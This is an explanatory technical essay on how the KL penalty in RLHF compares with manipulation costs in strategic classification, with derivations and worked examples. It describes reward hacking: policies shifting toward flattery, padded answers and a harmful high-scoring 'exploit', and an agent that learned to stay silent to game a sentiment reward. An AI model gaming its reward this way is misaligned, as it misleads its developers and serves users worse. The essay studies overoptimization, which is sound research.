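# KL divergence from a reference policy as a manipulation cost in reward-model optimization

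## Strategic classification and training against a reward model

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory about decision rules whose subjects can react to them. A bank scoring loan applications or a school scoring applicants fits its rule to data about people from before the rule existed. Once people know the rule, some of them change the attributes it scores. Each change takes money or effort, and in the theory this cost limits how much anyone changes.

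Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT, has a similar structure. Developers train a language model to raise a score that only approximates what people want from an answer, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The question connecting the two subjects is whether this penalty affects a language model the way the cost of a change affects a loan applicant.

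### The classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Its example is school admission. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so counting the books at home should help an admissions office. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the count matters can buy many books that nobody reads.

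In the formal version each member of a population has features x (here, the number of books) and a true label h(x), which is +1 for a student who will do well and −1 for one who will not. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible x. Contestant, who knows f, may then move from x to some other x'. The move has a manipulation cost c(x, x'), which is never negative and which both players know. Contestant's best response is the x' that maximizes

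f(x') − c(x, x').

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant changes its features only if the minimum cost of gaining acceptance is less than 2. Contestant does not change its features if f already accepts them or if that minimum cost is exactly 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(x') equals h(x), the label of Contestant's original features.

Suppose that a book costs 0.03 on this scale, and that the good students are exactly those from homes with more than 100 books. If Jury publishes a rule that accepts anyone above 100, a household with 40 books can buy 61 more for 1.83 and get in. Every household with at least 35 books can do the same. If Jury instead requires 167 books, a household with 101 buys 66 more for 1.98 and gets in. A household with 100 would need 67 more, which at 2.01 is more than acceptance is worth, so it doesn't buy them. The second rule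 makes no mistakes, although many of the book counts it acts on are inflated. Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold of this kind is the best Jury can do for a class of costs they call separable.

This is possible because the cost of books limits how much each household can raise its count, and Jury knows the limit and can account for it. If books were free, households could raise their counts as much as they liked, and the count would be useless to Jury.

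Later work uses variants of the same form. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) write the agent's objective as f(x') − λc(x, x'), where λ sets the weight of the cost relative to the classification. They note that researchers usually define c as a distance between the two sets of features.

### Gaming and improvement

Jury's payoff in this game depends on the original label, so a move can never make Contestant a better student. The model therefore gives a family no credit for reading the books it buys. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) objected that such models tend to treat all strategic effort as undesirable. A student can raise a test mark by learning the material, learning tricks peculiar to the test's format, or cheating, but a teacher wants only the first.

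*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the classification but not the true label, from improvement, which changes both. In terms of scores, gaming raises the score without raising true quality, while improvement raises both. Buying sixty-six books that nobody reads is gaming, but reading them aloud to a child is improvement, provided that being read to helps a child at school.

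That proviso is a causal claim, a point Miller and colleagues emphasize. Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. The screen encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but it encourages gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. They prove that designing classifiers that bring about improvement requires solving a causal inference problem.

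Whether agents improve depends as much on the costs of their actions as on whether the classifier looks at causes of quality. In one of their examples, the classifier looks only at a symptom of quality, but agents still improve because changing the cause and the symptom together costs less than faking the symptom alone. Costs can also favor manipulation. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who choose between manipulation, which has a low cost and an uncertain result, and improvement, which has a high cost and a certain result. Agents near the decision threshold choose manipulation, and if the cost of improvement is high enough, no agent chooses to improve.

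So a manipulation cost can limit movement of every kind, which is all that Jury needs in the original game. If the cost is higher for gaming than for improvement, it also steers people toward improvement. The price of books only limits movement, since a bookshop charges the same whether or not anyone opens the book.

### Training from human preferences

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

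In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called a policy, written π. It assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability of the response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this last stage of training begins.

The preferences take the form of comparisons because people are bad at marking on an absolute scale; Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that their judges could not do it consistently. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, judges read pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. The team then fitted a reward model r by minimizing, over all the comparisons,

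−log σ(r(preferred summary) − r(other summary)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A lead of 1 in the score amounts to a prediction that a judge will prefer that summary 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 to a prediction of 88%. The score r(y) is the proxy reward.

The reward model is a proxy because the judgments are noisy and finite, and because judges take shortcuts. When members of Ziegler's team picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and on the sentiment task they agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time. Their summarization policy became what they called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The team suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick check on accuracy.

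Whether that was gaming or improvement depends on how true quality is defined. The labelers judged it an improvement, but by a stricter standard for summaries perhaps it was not. Experimenters call the measure of true quality the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They could then score any policy on both measures without human labor. However, the gold reward in this setup is one particular model's score, and that model has errors of its own.

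Comparing the two measures can reveal overoptimization, the stage at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

### The KL penalty

Left to itself, the last step of training would push proxy reward as high as it could go. Developers therefore maximize

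(expected proxy reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward that one unit of divergence costs. KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the log of a response's new probability divided by its reference probability:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree on every response, and positive otherwise.

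Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a poem and only two replies are possible. The reference policy gives a blunt reply with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1. After training, each has probability 0.5. The log ratio is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the flattering reply and log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the blunt one. The KL divergence is the average of these weighted by the new probabilities, or 0.51 nats.

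Suppose the reward model scores flattery at 1 and bluntness at 0. The change then raises expected proxy reward from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. This gain exceeds the penalty if β is 0.5, when the penalty is 0.26, but not if β is 1, when it is 0.51. Always flattering would raise the reward by 0.9, but its divergence of 2.30 nats would give a larger penalty, 1.15, even with β at 0.5. The optimal policy lies between the reference policy and constant flattery, and is in general the reference policy with each response reweighted according to its proxy reward.

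The penalty is older than RLHF on large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from KL control, a part of control theory that studies how to pursue a reward while staying close to a prior policy. They had trained a neural network on example melodies, but the melodies it wrote wandered. They used rules of music theory as a reward, though they considered neither the rules nor the examples a complete guide. Penalizing divergence from the original network let them apply the rules without erasing what it had learned, and the melodies stayed varied.

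In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) next applied the penalty to chatbots, which they trained on a fixed set of past conversations. Where such data are sparse, reward estimates are noisy, and a maximizer selects the overestimates. They split the penalty into two parts. One rewards wording to which the prior model assigns high probability, which keeps the language realistic and close to the data. The other rewards entropy, or variety, which counters chatbots' tendency to repeat a few dull replies.

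Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to policies that learn from human comparisons and gave it three purposes: to preserve variety, to keep the policy near the range of responses in which the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Labelers in those tasks judged only style, such as whether a passage was cheerful, so the penalty accounted for a part of quality that the reward model did not measure. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two purposes.

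Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that the KL penalty is commonly used in the hope of getting good outcomes despite errors in the reward, and prove that it can fail for some kinds of error.

None of these teams set out to impose a manipulation cost, though their concern with the reward model's range of validity comes closest. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, point out that strategic behavior makes the data at decision time differ from the training data, and that the classifier itself causes the difference. Reward models have the same problem because they are fitted to responses from early policies, and training against them then produces different kinds of responses. In strategic classification, Jury anticipates how the inputs will change and adjusts the threshold. RLHF developers more often leave the reward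 model unchanged and limit how far the policy moves, or collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Ziegler's team did for summarization.

### Matching the parts

Both objectives take a score for the end point and subtract a penalty for moving there, and λ in Lv and colleagues' version has the same place in the formula as β. The two settings are less alike in who moves, what moves, and who set the penalty.

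An applicant has a stake in the decision, chooses a response and bears the manipulation cost, whereas a policy does not choose its own update. An optimization algorithm computes the update on behalf of the developer, who also supplied the reward model, so both Jury and Contestant act for the developer. Training also finds only an approximate maximum, but this difference matters less. People are imperfect maximizers too, as Lv and colleagues argue from the psychology of loss aversion, and the main results of Miller and colleagues require only approximate best responses.

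The two settings also differ in what changes. In strategic classification, the household itself changes, going from 40 books to 101. In the poem example, training shifted probability from the blunt reply to the flattering one, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. The blunt reply's term in the penalty was −0.59, whereas a manipulation cost cannot be negative. Only the average over responses is guaranteed to be nonnegative.

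Booksellers set the price of books, and the admissions office has no control over it. Levanon and Rosenfeld consider intermediate cases, such as a bank that looks at how many credit cards an applicant holds and also issues credit cards, which gives it some control over the cost of changing that number. An RLHF developer controls the manipulation cost completely by choosing both β and the reference policy. Ziegler's team found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. A penalty adjusted this way is hard to distinguish from a constraint on the divergence itself.

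| Part | Strategic classification | Training against a reward model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to raise | Classifier f | Reward model r (proxy reward) | Close |
| True quality | Label h(x), fixed by the original features | Gold reward of the new responses | Close, except that only the gold reward can register improvement |
| Charge for moving | Manipulation cost c(x, x') | β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Close in form |
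| Who the agent is | A person with a stake in the outcome | The policy, or the algorithm that updates it | Doubtful |
| What moves | One person's features, from x to x' | Probability across responses, from π_ref to π | Doubtful |
| Who sets the cost | Mostly the outside world | The developer | Doubtful |

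## How the KL penalty prices a change in behaviour

The KL penalty on a response depends on how probable the response was under the reference policy, unlike the price of a book in the admissions example, which is the same for every family however many already own it. The formula for the optimal policy shows exactly how the penalty depends on that probability.

### The optimal policy

Without a penalty, expected reward is highest for a policy that always gives the top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A perfect reward model would not prevent it, and they argue that developers would not want a model that could write only one response, even if that response were the best.

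With the penalty, both parts of the objective are averages over responses drawn from π, so Korbak and colleagues merge them. Training then maximizes the average of

r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The objective for each response is its proxy reward minus β times the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. This penalty increases as the policy gives the response more probability.

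The best π follows from one fact, that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from this alone, and Lambert takes much the same route. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the expression above equals

−β · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

The product in the denominator is the reference probability scaled by a factor that grows with the reward. Added up over all responses, these products come to some number Z, which is usually not 1. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

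π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π* into the expression and averaging over responses from π turns the whole objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends only on the reference policy, the rewards and β, so training cannot change it. Training can change only KL(π ‖ π*), which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimal policy, and the objective's highest value is β · log Z.

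An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting a derivative to zero for each response. This derivation shows more clearly that, at the optimum, reward minus KL penalty is the same for every response. If this difference were larger for one response, shifting a little probability toward it would raise the objective, and its penalty would grow until the difference matched that of the other responses.

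Dymetman notes that physicists know π* as a Boltzmann distribution, that control theorists were deriving its formula in the 2000s, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

A lead of β in proxy reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e, or about 2.72. If the reference policy gives one response 1,000 times less often than another, the rarer one needs a lead of about 6.9β to become equally common, because the natural log of 1,000 is about 6.9. Two responses with the same proxy reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy.

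### What a behavior costs

Developers usually care about kinds of behavior, such as flattery or refusal, that many different responses can show. Let p be the base rate of the behavior, its total probability under the reference policy. Suppose a new policy always shows the behavior but keeps the relative probabilities of the responses that show it. Each of those probabilities then grows by a factor of 1/p. The log ratio is log(1/p) for every response the new policy gives, so the KL divergence is also log(1/p). That is 4.6 nats for a behavior with a base rate of 1 in 100 and 6.9 nats for 1 in 1,000.

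No policy can always show the behavior for less. The reason is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes from a standard textbook. The rule compares two distributions in stages. Here it starts with how often the behavior occurs, then adds the divergence among responses that show it and among responses that do not. The added terms cannot be negative, and they vanish if the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The lowest cost of moving the behavior's frequency from p to a is therefore

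a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log[(1 − a) / (1 − p)].

| Base rate under π_ref | Cost of showing it 1 time in 10 (nats) | Half the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.82 |

The top row repeats the poem example, where flattery had a base rate of 0.1. The KL divergence grows slowly down the table, and always showing a behavior that is 1,000 times rarer adds only 6.9 nats. It grows faster and faster across the table. For a base rate of 0.01, raising the frequency to 0.5 adds 1.61 nats, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 3.00. The KL divergence added per unit of frequency grows without limit as the frequency a approaches 1, so the optimal policy never drops the other responses completely, however large the reward for doing so.

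When a is small but much larger than p, the KL divergence is approximately the first term of the formula, a · log(a/p). Kwa and colleagues use this approximation. They searched for token strings that would score highly under the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the best one they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2. Its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, since the string scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33. A policy that always showed a behavior with a base rate of about 1 in 630,000 would have the same KL divergence.

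If the reference policy never shows a behavior, p is zero and the KL penalty for it is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, count this as a strength of KL divergence because an outcome that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it. Language models rarely offer this protection in full, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Sampling settings that cut off the least likely tokens do create zeros, which is one reason Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), measured changes with a different divergence that stays finite.

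Cohen and colleagues also point out that the base rates come from a reference policy trained to imitate people. This policy must predict what people would do in unfamiliar situations, and it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The people's divergence from the model is then only about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of zero from it, even though its divergence from the people is infinite. The KL penalty for a behavior thus depends on the reference model's uncertainty as well as on people's habits.

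### Adding up over tokens

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text so far, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Tang and Munos (2025) state in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL divergence of whole responses, which is the average of this log ratio, is likewise the expected sum of the divergences at each token, with the text so far drawn from the new policy. Lambert's sample code estimates the divergence by adding up the log probabilities of the sampled tokens under each model and subtracting one total from the other.

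Policies that behave very differently can therefore have the same KL divergence from the reference. Suppose one policy writes 300-token answers and diverges from the reference by an average of 0.02 nats per token, for a total of 6 nats. Another policy might always open with a word that the reference would choose 1 time in 400, then continue exactly as the reference would after that word. Its divergence is also about 6 nats, all from the opening word. If that word reliably leads the reference model to a certain kind of answer, the policy will give that kind of answer too, and the rest of the answer adds no divergence.

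Cohen and colleagues saw a policy do something similar. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral playing the student. The agent earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as judged by a small sentiment model. The untrained Mixtral model was also the reference policy. By design, the agent could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

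With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. These made further silence more likely under the reference model, so each later empty turn added little to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent could not ensure silence every time, but it used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

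Lengthening the conversation on the same total KL budget lowered the divergence per token but did not bring the agent closer to normal teaching. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total KL divergence rather than per-token divergence. They also note that, because e^10 is about 22,000, a 10-nat budget would be enough to make a behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 22,000 habitual. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data contained a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply.

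Changes can be just as uneven when the reward has nothing to do with sentiment. *Sparse but Critical* compares models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics, with their base models token by token. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained without any KL penalty, predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions. In a model trained under tighter constraints, the figure was above 98%. Divergence was highest near the start of a response, and where predictions did change, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers was enough to recover the gains in accuracy. These measurements are not in nats of KL divergence, so they show where the changes occurred but not how large a KL penalty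 they would incur.

### Four responses

For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses: an ordinary answer A, a better answer B, a padded answer C that the reward model wrongly scores as high as B, and a harmful exploit D that gets a very high score. The two right-hand columns of the table show the calculation of the optimal policy for β = 1, when exp(r/β) is 1 for A, 2.718 for B and C, and 148.4 for D.

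| Response | π_ref | Proxy reward | Gold reward | π_ref · exp(r) | π* at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.421 |
| B, better | 0.200 | 1 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.327 |
| C, padded | 0.099 | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.162 |
| D, exploit | 0.001 | 5 | −2 | 0.148 | 0.089 |

The products add up to Z = 1.661, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Expected proxy reward is now 0.327 + 0.162 + 5 × 0.089, or 0.94, up from 0.30 under the reference policy. Expected gold reward is 0.327 − 2 × 0.089, or 0.15, down from 0.198.

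The log ratios are −0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and for C, and 4.49 for D. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.43 nats, and D contributes 0.40 of that. At the optimum, reward minus log ratio should equal log Z for every response, and here it is 0.51 for all four (for D, 5 − 4.49).

Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives the following.

| Policy | Share of D | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
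|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.198 |
| β = 2 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 8.9% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.5 | 88% | 5.8 | 4.5 | −1.71 |

Light optimization raises gold reward. At β = 2, the gain from the better answer exceeds the loss from the exploit, and gold reward peaks at about 0.26 when β is near 1.7. Gold reward falls as β decreases further, and between β = 1 and β = 0.5 the exploit, D, becomes dominant. The reference policy gives A 700 times as often as D, a gap of log 700, or 6.55 nats. D's proxy reward is 5 higher than A's, which offsets 5/β nats. That is 5 nats at β = 1, too little to close the gap, and 10 nats at β = 0.5, more than enough. A and D are equally likely when β is about 0.76.

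Such a sharp change makes β hard to set. Cohen and colleagues used a fixed budget instead because they could not find a workable penalty for their teacher. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. A penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything.

The formula for π* includes neither gold reward nor the effort of producing a response. If D were a brilliant answer with a gold reward of 5, or were one line long while A filled a page, the optimal policy would give D just as often and incur the same penalty for it. The penalty depends on how improbable a response is under the reference policy, not on the effort or harm involved. B and C have the same proxy reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and B stays about twice as common as C at every β. A manipulation cost c(x, x') would require an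 additional number for turning each response into each other one, and could give a different result.

Developers can forecast the effect on gold reward before any training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the change in any second reward equals its covariance, under the reference policy, with exp(r/β)/Z, the factor that multiplies each response's probability. Gold reward rises if the reference policy's responses with larger factors tend to have higher gold reward. At β = 1 the factors are 0.60 for A, 1.64 for B and C, and 89 for D. The covariance is −0.05, which matches the earlier fall in gold reward from 0.198 to 0.15.

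In principle, a developer can estimate this covariance by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them on both rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the estimate converges as the sample grows. However, small samples are misleading when an exploit is rare. A sample of 100 responses would contain no D about 90% of the time. From a typical sample without D, the developer would predict that gold reward rises from 0.20 to 0.36.

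### The price that training enforces

These results describe the optimum of the objective as written, but according to Tang and Munos, much published training code does not optimize that objective. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. Many programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses and take the gradient of the estimate. That gradient can be wrong even when the estimate is right on average, because the divergence depends on π both through the log ratio and through which responses the policy samples. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the log ratio.

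The penalty's effect depends on which estimate of the divergence the program uses. The gradient of the plain log ratio averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without discouraging any change in behaviour. A popular alternative, designed to be less noisy, yields the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. This divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, so it mainly penalizes making the reference's usual responses less likely. It adds little penalty for promoting a response the reference rarely gives.

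Tang and Munos also give the optimal policy for the swapped penalty, in which π(y) equals β · π_ref(y) divided by the gap between r(y) and a constant chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, that policy would produce the exploit D 79% of the time instead of 9%.

Many programs make a further error with long responses. They compute a separate penalty for each token and add the gradients, which ignores how each token affects the divergence of later tokens. The correct gradient includes this effect. Tang and Munos list the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that these errors may affect, and they found that correct gradients made the most difference when the KL divergence was large.

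## Moving a distribution and moving each agent

KL divergence measures the change in a whole distribution, but each household pays only for its own books, so comparing the two starts with adding up what all the households pay. Mathematicians have studied such sums since Gaspard Monge's work of 1781, and their results allow an exact comparison with the KL penalty.

### What a whole population pays

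In the game of Hardt and colleagues, Contestant is formally not one applicant but the whole population. After seeing the classifier f, Contestant produces a function Δ that gives every x a destination Δ(x). The payoff is the population average of

f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

Nothing in this average links one applicant to another, so Contestant does best by choosing the best destination for each x separately, and so a story about individual households describes the game correctly.

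Suppose three households have 40, 80 and 120 books, each additional book costs 0.03, and the school accepts anyone with more than 100. The first two households buy enough books to reach 101, paying 1.83 and 0.63, and the third buys none. The average cost is 0.82, and the distribution of book counts changes from (40, 80, 120) to (101, 101, 120).

Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it with two piles of dirt and a known cost for moving a unit of dirt from any place to any other. A transport plan lists how much dirt moves from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. The transport cost T_c(Q, P) is the lowest average cost among plans that turn the distribution P into Q.

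Contestant's average cost is always a transport cost in this sense. If a cheaper plan led to the same final distribution, it would bring the same average score for less money, and at least one agent would then do better than its own best response, which is impossible. This is an inference from the definitions of Hardt and colleagues, who do not mention transport. Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, state the connection outright for a similar game. They write f_ij for the share of the population that goes from features x_i to features x_j, and show that best responses maximize the sum of

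f_ij · [benefit at x_j − c(x_i, x_j)].

The shares leaving x_i must add up to the share that started there, but any number of people may arrive at x_j.

### Two identities

A transport cost can now take the place of the KL divergence in the training objective. Let P be the original distribution, r the reward and λ the weight on the cost. Then

max over Q of { E_Q[r] − λ · T_c(Q, P) } = E_P[ max over x' of { r(x') − λ · c(x, x') } ],

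where E_Q and E_P are averages under Q and P, and x on the right is drawn from P. The left side looks for the best distribution. The right side asks each agent for its best response and averages the results.

This is a standard theorem. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) use it in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* to train classifiers against an adversary who alters the data at a cost. The adversary raises the model's loss, which plays the role of the reward above.

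The proof uses the definition of T_c as the cost of the cheapest plan. Subtracting that cost is the same as choosing the plan that leaves the most reward, so the maximizer can choose Q and the plan together, using any plan that starts from P. The goal is then to maximize the average of r(x') − λc(x, x') over the plan's moves. Since P fixes only the starting points, the best plan sends each x to the x' where that difference is highest. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this last step the interchangeability principle and show that the identity holds exactly when the principle does. The principle can fail for technical reasons in infinite spaces, but not for a finite list of responses.

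The matching identity for the KL penalty is also standard, and the derivation of the optimal policy has already supplied it. The best value was β · log Z, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so

max over Q of { E_Q[r] − β · KL(Q ‖ P) } = β · log E_P[exp(r/β)].

The two formulas agree at the extremes. With an enormous penalty, both give the average reward under P, because nothing moves. With almost no penalty, both give the highest reward available, although the KL formula includes only rewards to which P already gives some probability.

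In between, the two identities describe different processes. The transport identity contains one maximum per agent, and no agent's decision depends on how many others there are or where they stand. The KL identity averages exp(r/β) over the responses that the reference policy already gives, instead of maximizing over destinations, and each response's new probability depends on that average. Removing the exploit D from the four-response example and giving its probability of 0.001 to A raises the optimal share of the better answer B from 0.327 to 0.359 at β = 1, although nothing about B has changed. With a transport cost, the same edit would leave every agent at B where it was.

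### The four responses with movement costs

This example treats the reference policy as a population of 1,000 responses: 700 ordinary answers (A), 200 better ones (B), 99 padded ones (C) and one exploit (D). Their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 5, and their gold rewards are 0, 1, 0 and −2. Each response is an agent that can turn into another response at a cost. Becoming C costs 0.5 because padding is easy, becoming B costs 2 because it takes real work, and becoming D costs 6. Staying put is free, and λ is 1. No agent gains by becoming A, so the cost of that move does not matter.

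The table gives proxy reward minus cost for each starting point and destination.

| Start | Number | Become B | Become C | Become D | Stay | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | Become C |
| B | 200 | – | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | Stay |
| C | 99 | −1 | – | −1 | 1 | Stay |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | – | 5 | Stay |

Every A becomes C and nobody else moves. The average of the best values is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.654. The other side of the identity is the new proxy reward minus the transport cost. The reward is 1.004 and the cost is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the difference is also 0.654.

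| | Reference | KL penalty, β = 1 | Movement costs, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.700 | 0.421 | 0 |
| B, better | 0.200 | 0.327 | 0.200 |
| C, padded | 0.099 | 0.162 | 0.799 |
| D, exploit | 0.001 | 0.089 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 0.30 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Gold reward | 0.198 | 0.15 | 0.198 |

Proxy reward rises by a similar amount in both cases. With movement costs, the whole rise is gaming, because the padding that produces it adds nothing to gold reward. With the KL penalty, B, C and D all become more common, so the rise is a mix of improvement, harmless gaming and harmful gaming.

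If the costs of B and C were exchanged, so that improving an answer cost 0.5 and padding it cost 2, every A would become B and gold reward would rise to 0.898. The KL-optimal policy would not change. To get a similar effect from the KL penalty, a developer would have to start from a reference policy in which B was already more probable than C by a wider margin.

Each solution is also a bad one by the other standard. The KL-optimal policy has a transport cost of 0.82, most of it for the 88 additional exploits at 6 each. Its proxy reward minus that cost is 0.12, less than the 0.30 that the population gets by not moving. The population that padded its answers has a KL divergence of 1.67 nats from the reference, and its proxy reward minus that is −0.66. (That λ and β are both 1 means little, since one is a price per unit of cost and the other a price per nat.)

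Training a policy with a KL penalty also leaves no record of what moved where. The policy's 89 exploits could have come from the As, or they could have come from the Bs while As became Bs. KL divergence is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities before and after training.

### Likelihoods and outcomes

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) explains that a divergence such as KL models a change in how likely the outcomes are, while a transport cost models a change in the outcomes themselves. It also shows that a single framework covers both, which is a reason not to treat the two as opposites.

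In that framework every outcome carries a weight. An agent can change its outcome, its weight or both, and the weights must average 1. The KL penalty corresponds to agents that never change their outcome. Write w for a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. The charge for changing a weight from 1 to w is then

w · log w − w + 1,

and the average of this charge over the reference population is exactly the KL divergence. For the optimal policy at β = 1, the weights of A, B, C and D are 0.60, 1.64, 1.64 and 89. The charges are 0.09, 0.17, 0.17 and 313, and their average over the 1,000 responses is 0.43 nats, as before.

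In this form, no charge is negative, which removes one of the mismatches with a manipulation cost. The blunt reply in the poem example had a log ratio of −0.59, but its charge is now 0.12. The remaining mismatch is that the weights must average 1. The exploit can reach a weight of 89 only if other responses lose weight, whereas a household can buy 61 books without reducing the number its neighbors own.

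### Similar responses and new ones

A transport cost can treat some responses as closer together than others. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a model naming what is in a picture of a small cat. The reference policy puts most of its probability on "cat", one new policy on "kitten", and another on "table". A transport cost based on closeness of meaning puts the "kitten" policy much nearer to the reference. KL divergence is infinite for both new policies because the reference gives neither "kitten" nor "table" any probability, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, is the same for both. Na and colleagues also trained language models with a transport penalty in place of the KL penalty.

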